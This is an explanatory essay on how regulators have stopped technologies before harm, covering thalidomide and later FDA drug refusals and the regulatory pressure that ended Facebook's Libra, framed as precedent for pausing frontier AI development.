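# How Regulators Have Stopped Technologies Before Harm, and What That Implies for Pausing Frontier AI

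## What it means to stop a technology before harm

Most regulation of a technology comes after it has caused harm. Governments made carmakers clean up exhaust only after millions of polluting cars were on the road. But occasionally a drug agency withholds a licence, a research funder suspends grants, or a government orders a product offline before anyone has shown that the technology has hurt people. These interventions serve as precedents in the debate over whether governments should be able to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, before a disaster.

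Facebook's digital currency, Libra, is a recent example. The company announced it in June 2019 but never launched it. Libra was to be a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer keeps its price steady by holding ordinary money or similar assets in reserve. The association of companies behind it, which later renamed the project Diem, first sought approval in Switzerland, then moved to the United States in 2021 to concentrate on a coin backed by dollars (Central Banking, *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology*). On January 31, 2022, Diem (2022) announced the sale of its assets to Silvergate, an American bank holding company. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, reported that a senior regulator had called it the best-designed stablecoin project the US government had seen, but said that talks with federal regulators had made it clear that the project "could not move ahead".

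A preemptive stop is an official act that blocks, suspends or indefinitely delays a technology before it is known to have caused harm in the authority's jurisdiction. The word "official" separates it from a company's own decision to drop a product, but the distinction is not always clear. Diem said that conversations with regulators led to its end, and did not mention a formal ban. In 1999 twelve EU member states, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend new authorisations of genetically modified crops, and approvals resumed only in 2004. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, count this as a de facto moratorium, although the EU's formal position was that none had ever existed.

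"Before harm" can mean three things. In the strictest sense, the technology has hurt nobody anywhere, which was true of Libra because nobody had used it. In a looser sense, only harm in the regulator's own country counts. American officials, for example, held up the sedative thalidomide while it was injuring unborn children in Europe. In a third sense, the harm may already be under way, but nobody has yet traced it to its cause. This was the case when the thalidomide application reached Washington in 1960. The definition above combines the last two senses, since it depends on what people knew and about which place. It therefore includes agencies that refused a licence after reading of injuries abroad, which takes less foresight than refusing without any evidence of injury. But the strict sense would exclude the cases with the best evidence, because if every country stops a technology at once,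 there is no country in which to see what it would have done.

An authority can stop a technology by refusing permission, or by delaying a decision for longer than the project's investors can wait. It can also force a redesign, which is the hardest form to classify because whether it counts as stopping the technology depends on whether the feature regulators feared remains. Libra went through a redesign before the project ended, and Diem credited feedback from governments for substantial changes. Withdrawal soon after release, as when a US order took two AI models offline in June 2026, is the weakest form of acting before harm, since people have already used the product and may have come to harm that nobody has noticed.

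### The dilemma of control

An authority that stops a technology before harm acts when it knows least about it. The usual reason for doing so comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, who published it in 1980. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his argument that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become costly and slow. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* reproduces the best-known version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

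*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law who also co-wrote the moratorium study, explains how the dilemma arises. A technology's effects appear only once firms have built it into products, sold them widely and let people change their habits around them. Over the same period, the technology becomes harder to control because those firms and users acquire an interest in carrying on. An authority that stops a technology preemptively acts while stopping it is still easy, but before the effects are known, so it accepts the risk of being wrong.

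The size of that risk varies a good deal. Parson rejects the starkest version of the dilemma, based on the record of the past half century. New technologies often do damage through old and well-understood channels, such as a known pollutant, so regulators can foresee the harm even when the technology is unfamiliar. In publicly funded science, by contrast, knowledge of the danger may be very poor, but control is strong because funders can attach conditions or withhold money and the researchers know one another. Parson finds the hardest cases among harms with a newly discovered cause, harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and technologies so loosely defined that a rule aimed at the name will miss the activity. Parson lists artificial intelligence among these loosely defined technologies.

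For AI, the current worry is the second half of the dilemma. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines whether major governments would still have the capacity to restrict frontier development if they came to believe that continuing it posed unacceptable risks. It proposes that they gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production and restrict some research. This resembles one of Collingridge's own remedies, which is to keep several options open so that mistakes remain easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers neglect this remedy. A moratorium, which Herzog and Parson define as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity, can also keep options open for a while.

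### Success, and what would have happened anyway

A preemptive stop counts as successful if the planned deployment did not go ahead, the feared harm did not occur where the stop applied, and the stop held until the reasons for it changed. A temporary halt can meet the last condition if it ends because tests came back clean, but not if it ends because its backers lost interest. Libra easily meets the first two conditions, but the third is arguable. In July 2026, Bonk (2026) reported that Visa, Mastercard and Coinbase had launched a new global stablecoin, and a month later Hutchinson (2026) described Facebook's parent company offering other firms' coins to advertisers and creators. Either the reasons for stopping Libra had changed by then or they had applied to Facebook in particular.

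These tests do not settle whether the stop was a good idea. A false alarm, meaning a stop imposed on something that would not have caused the feared harm, automatically passes the second test. To tell a false alarm from a stop that prevented harm, one would have to know what would have happened without the stop, which nobody can observe.

In the familiar case of the year 2000 computer bug, programmers around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits. Within an hour of midnight, the worst failure reported in New Zealand or Australia was a bus ticket machine printing the wrong date. Some people took the quiet night as proof that the danger was never real. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points to the code reviews and preparedness exercises, which had found ample evidence of serious trouble ahead. The quiet night is consistent with both views,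 and only the testing done beforehand is evidence that the danger was real.

The difficulty is worse with rare catastrophes. An activity with a 9.5 percent chance of disaster every year still has about a one-in-twenty chance of running for thirty years without one, so a clean record of that length cannot rule out a risk that nobody would knowingly accept. Parson makes this point about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, and about particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. Both went ahead after expert review, and nothing terrible followed. Parson concedes that one may credit the review, or may see people "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky".

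A second counterfactual, easily confused with the first, is whether the developers would have given up anyway. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates how much protests changed the probability of an outcome. In one case, a Harvard experiment would have released reflective particles into the stratosphere, but its advisory committee put it on hold after Swedish environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council objected. Harrison estimated that the protests made this outcome 30 to 60 percentage points more likely. The estimate for a similar British project was only 10 to 30 points, partly because its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Harrison spent a few hours on each case, so the figures are informed guesses. Libra raises the same doubt to a lesser degree. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the head of Facebook's digital wallet insisted that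 the association, not the company, had decided to sell.

Three kinds of evidence partly help with the first counterfactual. The best is another country that allowed the technology, provided the two countries are otherwise alike and what happens in one does not affect the other. The millennium bug fails the second condition. South Korea and Russia did little to prepare and came through well, but software firms had distributed their patches worldwide, so both countries benefited from work done in better-prepared ones. Harm can also spread between countries. An escaped virus would cross borders, and the effects of a dangerous AI system might too, leaving no unaffected country for comparison.

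Tests run during the halt are a second source of evidence, but only if the halt allows them. Herzog and Parson therefore want a risk moratorium to cover the dangerous activity without obstructing the research needed to assess it. Research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, has been obstructed in this way. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown them to be safe, while the evidence on safety is missing because opponents have blocked the experiments.

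The remaining source of evidence is experience after the halt ends. Biologists resumed their gene-splicing work under cautious guidelines, and the authorities later relaxed them without mishaps. This is fair evidence that the original fear was too strong, but it is weaker than it looks because the resumed work, unlike the work that had stopped, was done under containment rules.

### Which cases people remember

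Anyone reasoning from a few well-known stops also has to ask how those became well known. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has been assembling a broader list of technologies that people delayed, declined to build or abandoned. Maas put the total at "about 160 candidate cases" and cautioned that many needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay drawn from the project, defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. This is broader than a preemptive stop because it does not require a regulator.

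Many of Maas's 160 cases had causes other than concern about harm. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as worries about risk. French hovertrains failed because of conflicts of interest within the state elite. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other technologies were stopped because those in charge thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, or because of infighting or diplomatic haggling. Maas finds only a few cases in which restraint reflected real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Counting all 160 as proof that governments can hold back a dangerous technology would therefore badly overstate their power.

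Maas worries more about the opposite error, overlooking technologies that were stopped. New weapons and failed arms treaties are remembered, while a machine that nobody built gets a footnote at most. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, and so miss that people had a real choice. Both biases are probably at work, and they do not cancel neatly. Fame adds a third bias, because the best-known stops are likely to make regulators look wiser than they are on average. An American agency's delay in approving thalidomide is famous because the drug caused a disaster elsewhere, which vindicated the delay. Had the drug proved harmless, few people would now remember that the agency was slow to approve it.

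One response is to tighten the criterion. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value and held back over harms that would not have fallen directly on them. This excludes products that nobody wanted. The organisation's biggest doubt about its cases, which include nuclear power and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, is whether the gains would have gone to anyone in a position to act. The choice of which technologies to compare matters just as much. Harrison disagrees with the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, who looked mainly at general-purpose inventions such as the printing press and concluded that technologies spread by default. Harrison chose comparisons by who was driving the technology and why others wanted it restrained, and found several that protest had helped to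 hold back. Because the findings depend so much on which cases are chosen, case studies can explain how a stop works or fails, but not how often attempted stops succeed.

### The parts of a stop

Every preemptive stop has five parts, and a weakness in any of them can undo it. One is the legal hook, the existing power the authority uses, such as a licence, a funding condition or an export rule. New legislation is slow, so the hook usually predates the technology and may fit it awkwardly.

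The evidentiary threshold is how much proof of danger, or of safety, an authority needs before it may act, and the burden of proof determines who must supply it. If the developer has to show safety, an agency can stop a product just by remaining unconvinced, but if the agency has to show danger, a lack of evidence favours the developer. The precautionary principle holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious harm. It lowers the evidentiary threshold, though courts differ over how far.

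The coalition that supports a stop can include the people whose work would halt. Herzog and Parson note that insiders may back a moratorium out of concern for the public, or because they expect outsiders to impose something harsher if they do nothing. The most prominent example is the July 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, which leading experts in the field championed, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. The halt was voluntary and became an official stop only when funders wrote rules.

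The chokepoint is a party or input that the technology cannot do without. For much of biology it is the public funder, and for frontier AI the leading candidate is the supply of advanced chips. A good chokepoint is also easy to watch. AI Impacts argues that a half-built nuclear reactor is hard to mistake for anything else, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

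The last element is the exit condition, the finding, date or act that ends the halt. Herzog and Parson distinguish a fixed period, an outside event and a decision procedure such as a majority vote. Their twelve historical moratoria suggest that no safety result will satisfy opponents who think an activity wrong in itself, as many do with human cloning. A moratorium then becomes a ban that its supporters lacked the votes to pass. A conditional pause, the form that some propose for frontier AI, needs one stated condition to start the halt and another to end it.

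The main cases differ on all five parts:

| Technology | Who acted | What kind of stop |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, a sedative | US Food and Drug Administration | Delay from 1960 until the maker withdrew its application in 1962 |
| Civil supersonic flight over land | US Federal Aviation Administration | Ban in 1973 |
| Recombinant DNA research | Leading biologists, then US research funders | Voluntary halt in 1974, then resumption under safety rules |
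| Blinding laser weapons | States, by treaty | Ban agreed in 1995 |
| Genetically modified crops | A blocking group of EU member states | Unacknowledged suspension of approvals, 1999 to 2004 |
| LightSquared, a wireless network | US Federal Communications Commission | Conditional permission in 2011, which the agency moved to revoke in 2012 |
| Gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more transmissible or dangerous | US government, as funder | Funding pause from 2014 |
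| Libra, later Diem | US financial regulators | Redesign, then abandonment in 2022 |
| Two AI models | US government | Order that took them offline in June 2026 |

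## Drugs refused in one country and sold in another

Governments stop medicines before sale more routinely than any other product. Medicines also offer the best chance of seeing what a stop prevented, because a company refused approval in one country often sells the drug in another. The best-known example is thalidomide, which European doctors were prescribing while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withheld approval.

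### How approval before sale works

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first persuade the FDA that it is safe and effective. After chemistry work and animal tests, the company sends the agency its plans for trials on people, which may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. If the trials go well, it applies for permission to market the drug. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, described the three parts of an application in an oral history for the FDA. The chemistry part explains what is in the drug and how the manufacturer will keep every batch the same. The animal studies look for harmful doses, and the clinical reports record what happened to patients. Specialists review each part, and a serious gap in any of them is enough to hold the drug back.

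The company must prove that its drug is both safe and effective. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, examined applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. Many of those that failed at first did so because the data did not establish whether the drug was safe or effective, in some cases because the right dose was uncertain.

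The FDA also has a deadline for each decision, usually ten months, or six for priority drugs. If it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market, whereas in 1960 the drug would have gone on sale. If the FDA decides against the drug, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies, and the company can supply what is missing, withdraw the application, or in most cases ask for a hearing. If the company doesn't answer within a year, the FDA may treat that as a request to withdraw, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letter Database* (2026).

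### Kelsey and the sixty-day clock

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, after a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, had poisoned more than a hundred Americans. The Act required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, recalled that reviewers were reminded on the fifty-ninth day, and understood that one application had taken effect because nobody had replied.

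According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, reviewers could get another 60 days to review a drug, without approving or rejecting it, by finding its application incomplete. They had to specify what was missing, but they did not have to show that the drug would hurt anyone.

Frances Kelsey received the thalidomide application in September 1960, about a month after joining the FDA. Her supervisors gave it to their newest reviewer because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. Europeans had been taking the drug since about 1957, and the American company, Richardson-Merrell, wanted it in pharmacies by Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Kelsey reviewed the application with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes their finding that it was "incomplete in many respects". Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes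 in the company's translations of the original chemical studies. Oyama pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival after large doses proved little about its safety. Kelsey objected that the company's glowing claims rested on about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies.

Merrell sent more material, and the reviewers found more gaps. In late January or early February 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor named Leslie Florence. It reported that patients who had taken thalidomide for some time had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet that might be irreversible. The side effect was already known in Europe, where it had led Germany to make the drug prescription-only, but the FDA had not known about it. Joseph Murray, Merrell's contact with the agency, had read the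 same letter and not mentioned it. In May, Kelsey wrote to Murray that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage without disclosing it forthrightly.

The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that several drugs could harm a fetus or newborn at doses that did not harm adults. She reasoned that if a few months on thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, up to nine months of exposure might harm a fetus. Merrell had studied only women in late pregnancy. It would not do another study, but it offered to put a warning on the label. In September 1961 it brought its investigators to Washington to argue for the drug. They stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. On November 30, Murray told the agency that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over reports of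 birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

Kelsey did not foresee that thalidomide would cause birth defects. She recalled that the reviewers had not been thinking of missing arms or legs, that their objections were largely theoretical, and that the news from Germany surprised her. She could document nerve damage in adults, and that was enough to keep her asking for more evidence until someone else discovered the birth defects.

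### What the trial tablets did

While the FDA was keeping thalidomide off the market, Merrell sent more than 2.5 million free tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant. Merrell called this a clinical trial, but it had told its salesmen that approval was close, and some doctors understood that they did not need to keep careful records. Many patients did not know the drug was unapproved.

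The FDA was slow to learn how many doctors had thalidomide. In December 1961 Merrell wrote to the thirty or forty investigators named in its application, and the FDA assumed that nobody else had the drug. It did not receive the full list of more than a thousand doctors until late April 1962, and Merrell did not report the recall complete until July. Tablets therefore remained in doctors' offices for several months after the danger was known.

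The FDA traced about seventeen affected births in the United States. Kelsey attributed ten of them to tablets from the American trials and said the other mothers had obtained the drug overseas. The Embryo Project attributes all seventeen to the trial patients, but Kelsey's breakdown is more detailed, and she worked at the agency during the inquiry. The true number was probably higher. HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative* calls seventeen a gross underestimate, noting that one obstetrician alone admitted giving the drug to 80 pregnant women. Kelsey conceded that nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused, and that patients who had never been told what they were taking could hardly report it. But even a total several times larger would be small beside the usual estimate of 10,000 or more children injured worldwide.

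The trial tablets also confused the search for the cause. H. Weicker, who was investigating the deformities in Germany, asked American medical centres whether they had seen any. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported cases. The German manufacturer had given the impression that thalidomide was already on sale in the United States, so the scarcity of American cases seemed to show that the drug was not the cause. Had Weicker known that Americans could not buy it, that scarcity would have been evidence against the drug.

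### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to tighten the drug laws. In July 1962, with his bill losing momentum, he alerted the press to thalidomide, and the Washington Post ran a striking article by Morton Mintz. Kelsey recalled that years of fighting over the legislation "suddenly melted away". The Kefauver-Harris Amendments passed that autumn without opposition.

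The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments ended the automatic approval of new drugs when the FDA did not object in time. After that, a company needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, and it had to supply substantial evidence that the drug worked as well as evidence that it was safe. The FDA could therefore reject a safe drug for being ineffective, which it had no clear power to do in 1960.

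The amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963 also closed the loophole that had let Merrell hand out its tablets. Before testing a drug on people, a company now had to give the FDA its chemistry, its animal results and its trial plans, including who would run the trials. It had to report alarming side effects immediately. Doctors running trials had to keep proper records and, under a last-minute addition by Senator Jacob Javits, get patients' consent. These rules let the agency stop a dangerous trial, whereas Kelsey could only delay a sale. They also made new drugs slower and more expensive to develop, and economists have argued ever since about how much that delay harms patients. Proposals to license AI models as governments license drugs usually follow this later system, in which the developer must make its case before release.

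### Three drugs from the 2000s

The 1962 system has produced its own comparisons between countries, on a much smaller scale than thalidomide. Three drugs are the usual examples.

Rimonabant was a weight-loss pill from the French company Sanofi-Aventis that blocked the brain receptors on which cannabis acts. The European Union approved it in June 2006, and Sanofi sold it in Britain, Germany and other European countries as Acomplia. In June 2007 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 0 against approving it, because patients taking it in trials had more depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts than those taking a placebo. Sanofi withdrew its American application within weeks, so the FDA never issued a final refusal. In October 2008 the European Medicines Agency concluded that the drug roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders and recommended suspending it. Sanofi stopped selling it,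 and the drug's European licence ended in January 2009.

Both regulators had seen much the same trials. They disagreed over whether warnings to doctors could keep vulnerable patients away from the drug, and experience in Europe suggested that they could not. Rimonabant is therefore the cleanest of the three comparisons. But the most precise evidence came from a heart-disease trial of about 18,700 people, which Sanofi ended early. Serious psychiatric side effects occurred in 2.5 percent of those on rimonabant and 1.3 percent of those on a placebo. Four people on rimonabant died by suicide, compared with one on the placebo. That trial would have revealed the danger even if no country had approved the drug.

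AstraZeneca's ximelagatran was an anti-clotting pill meant to replace warfarin, an old drug that requires regular blood tests. The FDA refused it in October 2004 because of liver damage. In the long-term trials, about 8 percent of patients taking it had liver enzymes at more than three times the normal limit, a sign of injury, compared with about 1 percent of patients on other treatments. European regulators had approved it only for up to 11 days of use after hip or knee surgery, and AstraZeneca sold it for that purpose in Germany and several other countries. The company withdrew it worldwide in February 2006, after a patient in a trial of 35-day treatment suffered severe liver injury.

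The FDA was right that the drug could injure the liver, but the injury that led to its withdrawal occurred in a trial of a longer course than European doctors were allowed to prescribe, so the European restriction may have protected patients. AstraZeneca withdrew the drug because the injury had appeared after treatment ended, which meant that monitoring patients while they took the pills might not protect them.

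Lumiracoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Novartis sold in Australia, Brazil, Canada and much of Europe, fits the pattern least well. In August 2007 Australia cancelled its registration after eight reports of serious liver reactions, including two deaths and two liver transplants. The FDA turned the drug down on safety grounds about seven weeks later, in late September. Canada withdrew it in October, and the European Medicines Agency recommended withdrawal in December. The FDA decided after the harm had surfaced in Australian patients, so its refusal shows the value of deciding late more than it shows foresight.

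### Refused drugs that stayed on sale

These three cases are famous because the drugs failed. To judge how often the FDA's refusals prevent harm, one also has to look at refused drugs that stayed on sale in other countries. In April 2007 the FDA rejected etoricoxib, a Merck painkiller from the same family as lumiracoxib, because of its risks to the heart. Dozens of other countries had approved it, and European doctors still prescribe it. Vildagliptin, a Novartis diabetes drug, has been sold in Europe since 2007. That year the FDA asked for more data on patients with kidney disease, and the company chose not to pursue American approval. Sugammadex, which reverses muscle relaxants after surgery, went on sale in Europe in 2008. The FDA refused it that year over allergic reactions, refused it again later, and approved it in December 2015.

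But staying on sale is weak evidence of safety. Doctors notice liver failure in a healthy person with a sore knee, and a few reports were enough to get lumiracoxib withdrawn. A drug that slightly increases the number of heart attacks among older people with arthritis could do more harm without any doctor noticing, because some of those patients would have heart attacks anyway. European regulators handle etoricoxib's risk with warnings and restrictions, as they tried to do with rimonabant. Sugammadex is a clearer case of a refusal that kept a useful drug from patients, since the FDA eventually agreed with European regulators and approved it.

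The JAMA study gives a rough idea of how often the FDA later approves drugs it first refused. Of 302 applications, the agency approved 151 at the first attempt. It later approved 71 of the other 151, after a median delay of 435 days. Most of those 71 refusals were requests for better evidence, which the companies then supplied, so they shouldn't all be counted as false alarms. But they show that a refusal is a poor predictor of whether a drug is dangerous.

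The FDA had not approved the other 80 drugs by the end of the study. Someone would have to trace each one to learn how many stayed safely on sale abroad, and many were probably never sold anywhere. The examples on both sides therefore cannot give a success rate. They show that the FDA has sometimes kept out drugs that injured people elsewhere, and sometimes drugs that other regulators have found acceptable for well over a decade.

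### Approvals made against a deadline

Comparisons between countries are difficult because doctors, doses and patients differ. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, looked instead for a comparison within the FDA. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees and the agency promises to decide on their drugs by set dates. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Carpenter suspected that reviewers were hurrying to approve drugs as deadlines approached.

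Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a March 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14 percent later came off the market over safety problems or acquired a "black box" warning, the strongest kind the FDA requires, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

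The FDA disputed both the interpretation and the data. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, described the deadlines as "guidelines". Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, wrote to the journal, and the agency pointed out mistakes in the list of warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in July 2008 Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had errors too. The corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about thirteen) and 5 percent of 226 others (about eleven). Because these numbers were so small, a handful of missed warnings cut the ratio from nearly five to one to three to one.

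In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines and that those drugs again had more safety problems after approval. They suspected that the problems arose at the end of a review, when staff should be settling the wording of labels and plans for managing risks. They also described the agency's incentive to meet deadlines. A missed deadline is immediately visible and is sure to bring a budget penalty, while the harm from a poor decision is hard to measure and may not appear for years.

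A less damning explanation is that drugs with ambiguous safety data take longer to review, so they are more likely both to reach the deadline and to need a warning later, even if the deadline does no harm. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the 2012 study had left out obvious factors of this kind and contained several clear errors. When they reran the analysis with cleaned data and added such factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the result, since one of these critics had defended the FDA in the first dispute and Carpenter had a published finding to protect. The bunching of decisions before deadlines is well supported, but the harm to patients remains in doubt.

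### What refusal letters show

Until 2025 the FDA generally published a refusal letter only after it had approved the drug, so the public learned of other refusals mainly from the drug companies. In July 2025 the agency released more than 200 letters at once, but most were already public and all concerned products that later won approval, according to Eglovitch's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (2025). In September the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. It paused the releases in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the policy, then resumed them that July with 14 more letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026).

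Most of the letters in the first collection cite quality or manufacturing problems. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* counted 202 of them. *CRL dashboard*, an independent project that coded 284 letters from the same release, found facility inspection concerns in 58 percent and clinical concerns in 28 percent. The JAMA study found almost the opposite. Among its 151 failed applications, 32 percent fell short on effectiveness, 26 percent on safety and 27 percent on both, leaving 15 percent with only manufacturing or labelling problems.

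The two samples cover different sets of drugs. A company can repair a factory and reapply, so a collection limited to drugs that were eventually approved will contain many manufacturing problems and few drugs that did not work. The JAMA study included drugs that were never approved, and it covered only drugs with new active ingredients. European records, which include refused drugs, are consistent with its findings. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* reviewed 47 applications that failed in the EU between 2021 and 2025 and found that weak clinical evidence was the most consistent concern.

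Objections like Kelsey's, based on a harm nobody has yet observed, are uncommon. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis in which theoretical risks, inferred from how a drug works or from related compounds, appeared in 7 percent of first refusal letters. The FDA usually refuses a drug because of something in the data or because the data are insufficient.

If regulators published more about their refusals, researchers could follow refused drugs abroad and count how many did harm there. The European Medicines Agency publishes a report when it refuses a drug. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports a proposal that the FDA add neutral summaries to its refusal letters and set a fixed date for releasing them. But such comparisons may become rarer. *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (FDA, 2026) reports that the agency's drug centre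 sent refusal letters for 18 drugs in 2025 and approved 46 new ones, 32 of them before any other country. When the FDA approves a drug first, its reviewers have fewer foreign patients to learn from, and so less of the kind of evidence Kelsey got from Florence's letter.

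## How pressure on banks and partners stopped Facebook's Libra

Facebook announced Libra, a private digital currency, in June 2019. No American agency had a power over private digital money comparable to the licensing power that Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration over drugs. Officials still stopped Libra, mainly by making the companies it relied on unwilling to take part.

### What Libra was and what officials feared

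Libra was to be a digital token that people could send one another through Facebook's apps. An association in Geneva would issue the tokens and back them with bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies, so a Libra's value would follow a basket of currencies instead of the dollar alone. More than two dozen companies, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe, planned to join the association at $10 million each. Facebook would be one member among many, but its subsidiary would build the wallet in which most people were likely to keep their tokens.

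Financial regulators worried most about a run. Holders of a stablecoin expect to exchange each token for a predictable sum. If they begin to doubt that the reserve covers every token, each does best by cashing in first. The issuer then has to sell the reserve quickly, which lowers prices and creates the shortfall holders feared. One objection specific to Libra, Fortune (2019) reported, was that the association's members had only limited liability, so nobody could be sure they would make up a loss. Fortune also put the number of potential users at 2.4 billion, which meant a run could threaten the wider financial system from the first day.

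Officials also feared that criminals would use Libra to launder money, since the tokens would cross borders easily. Central banks worried that if people in a country with a weak currency moved their savings into Libra, that country's central bank would lose some of its influence over credit and prices.

Facebook's record made Libra harder to accept. In July 2019, while Congress was holding hearings on Libra, the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion over privacy. Warren (2026), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, restates the fears of that time that Facebook could use payment data in its advertising business and cut competitors off from payments, and that taxpayers would probably have to pay for a bailout.

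### The partners leave

On July 2, two weeks after the announcement, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked Facebook to pause Libra. On July 10 Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, told the same committee that Libra "cannot go forward" until Facebook had dealt with serious concerns, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed chief calls for Facebook to halt Libra project* (2019). He also said that Libra did not fit "neatly or easily within our regulatory scheme" but could become systemic in scale, according to The Block's *Fed's Powell says Libra can't move forward without addressing lingering concerns*. On July 15 the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, voiced "very serious concerns", as the Senate Banking Committee chairman noted in his opening statement the next morning (Crapo, 2019). David Marcus, the Facebook executive in charge of the project, then testified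 to both houses of Congress.

David Gerard, who wrote a book on Libra, argues that those hearings killed the plan and that the later years were "hot air slowly wheezing out" (Gerard, 2020). This is a fair description of the original plan for a currency based on a basket, but it is less convincing about the dollar token that replaced it, which came much closer to launching.

The partners began to leave in October, starting with PayPal on Friday, October 4. The following Tuesday, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, two Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the chief executives of Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Brown Warn Payments Providers Of Risks With Libra Association* reproduces the letter to Visa. The senators argued that Facebook wanted to offer financial services without being regulated as a financial company, and was passing compliance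 work to members that were already regulated, so any weakness in Facebook's controls would become a weakness in theirs. They pointed out that Facebook Messenger accounted for 12 million of the previous year's 18.4 million reports of child sexual abuse images, and asked what might happen if Facebook combined encrypted messages with anonymous payments. They also warned that companies that joined could expect regulators to look hard at "all payment activities", including those unrelated to Libra.

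Schatz and Brown could not carry this out themselves, because they were in the Senate minority and a senator cannot order an inspection of Visa. But three days later Visa, Mastercard and Stripe all withdrew, along with eBay and the Latin American payments firm Mercado Pago. On October 14 the remaining 21 members signed the association's charter in Geneva.

The letter probably sped up these departures more than it caused them. PayPal had already gone, and Visa had told investors that it would join only if the association satisfied regulators. Banking Dive reported that the Treasury had separately asked Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and PayPal how Libra would fit into their anti-money-laundering programmes. This carried more legal weight than the senators' letter because the Treasury enforces those rules. The companies could also leave easily, since they had signed only nonbinding agreements and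 their $10 million contributions were not yet due.

### From Geneva to a California bank

Ministers and central bankers from the G7, a group of seven large economies, discussed Libra on October 17. The G7's *Chair's Statement on Stablecoins* (2019) said that "no global stablecoin project should begin operation" until projects had adequately addressed the legal and regulatory risks. France, which held the chair, had requested the study behind the statement in June, just after Facebook announced Libra. Its finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said the existing legal framework was "clearly not ready" to control the risks, as Fontana reports in *No stable cryptocurrencies can be created without strict regulations, warns G7*. Mark Carney, governor of the Bank of England, told the UK parliament that regulators would not wait until after Libra's launch to work out how to supervise it.

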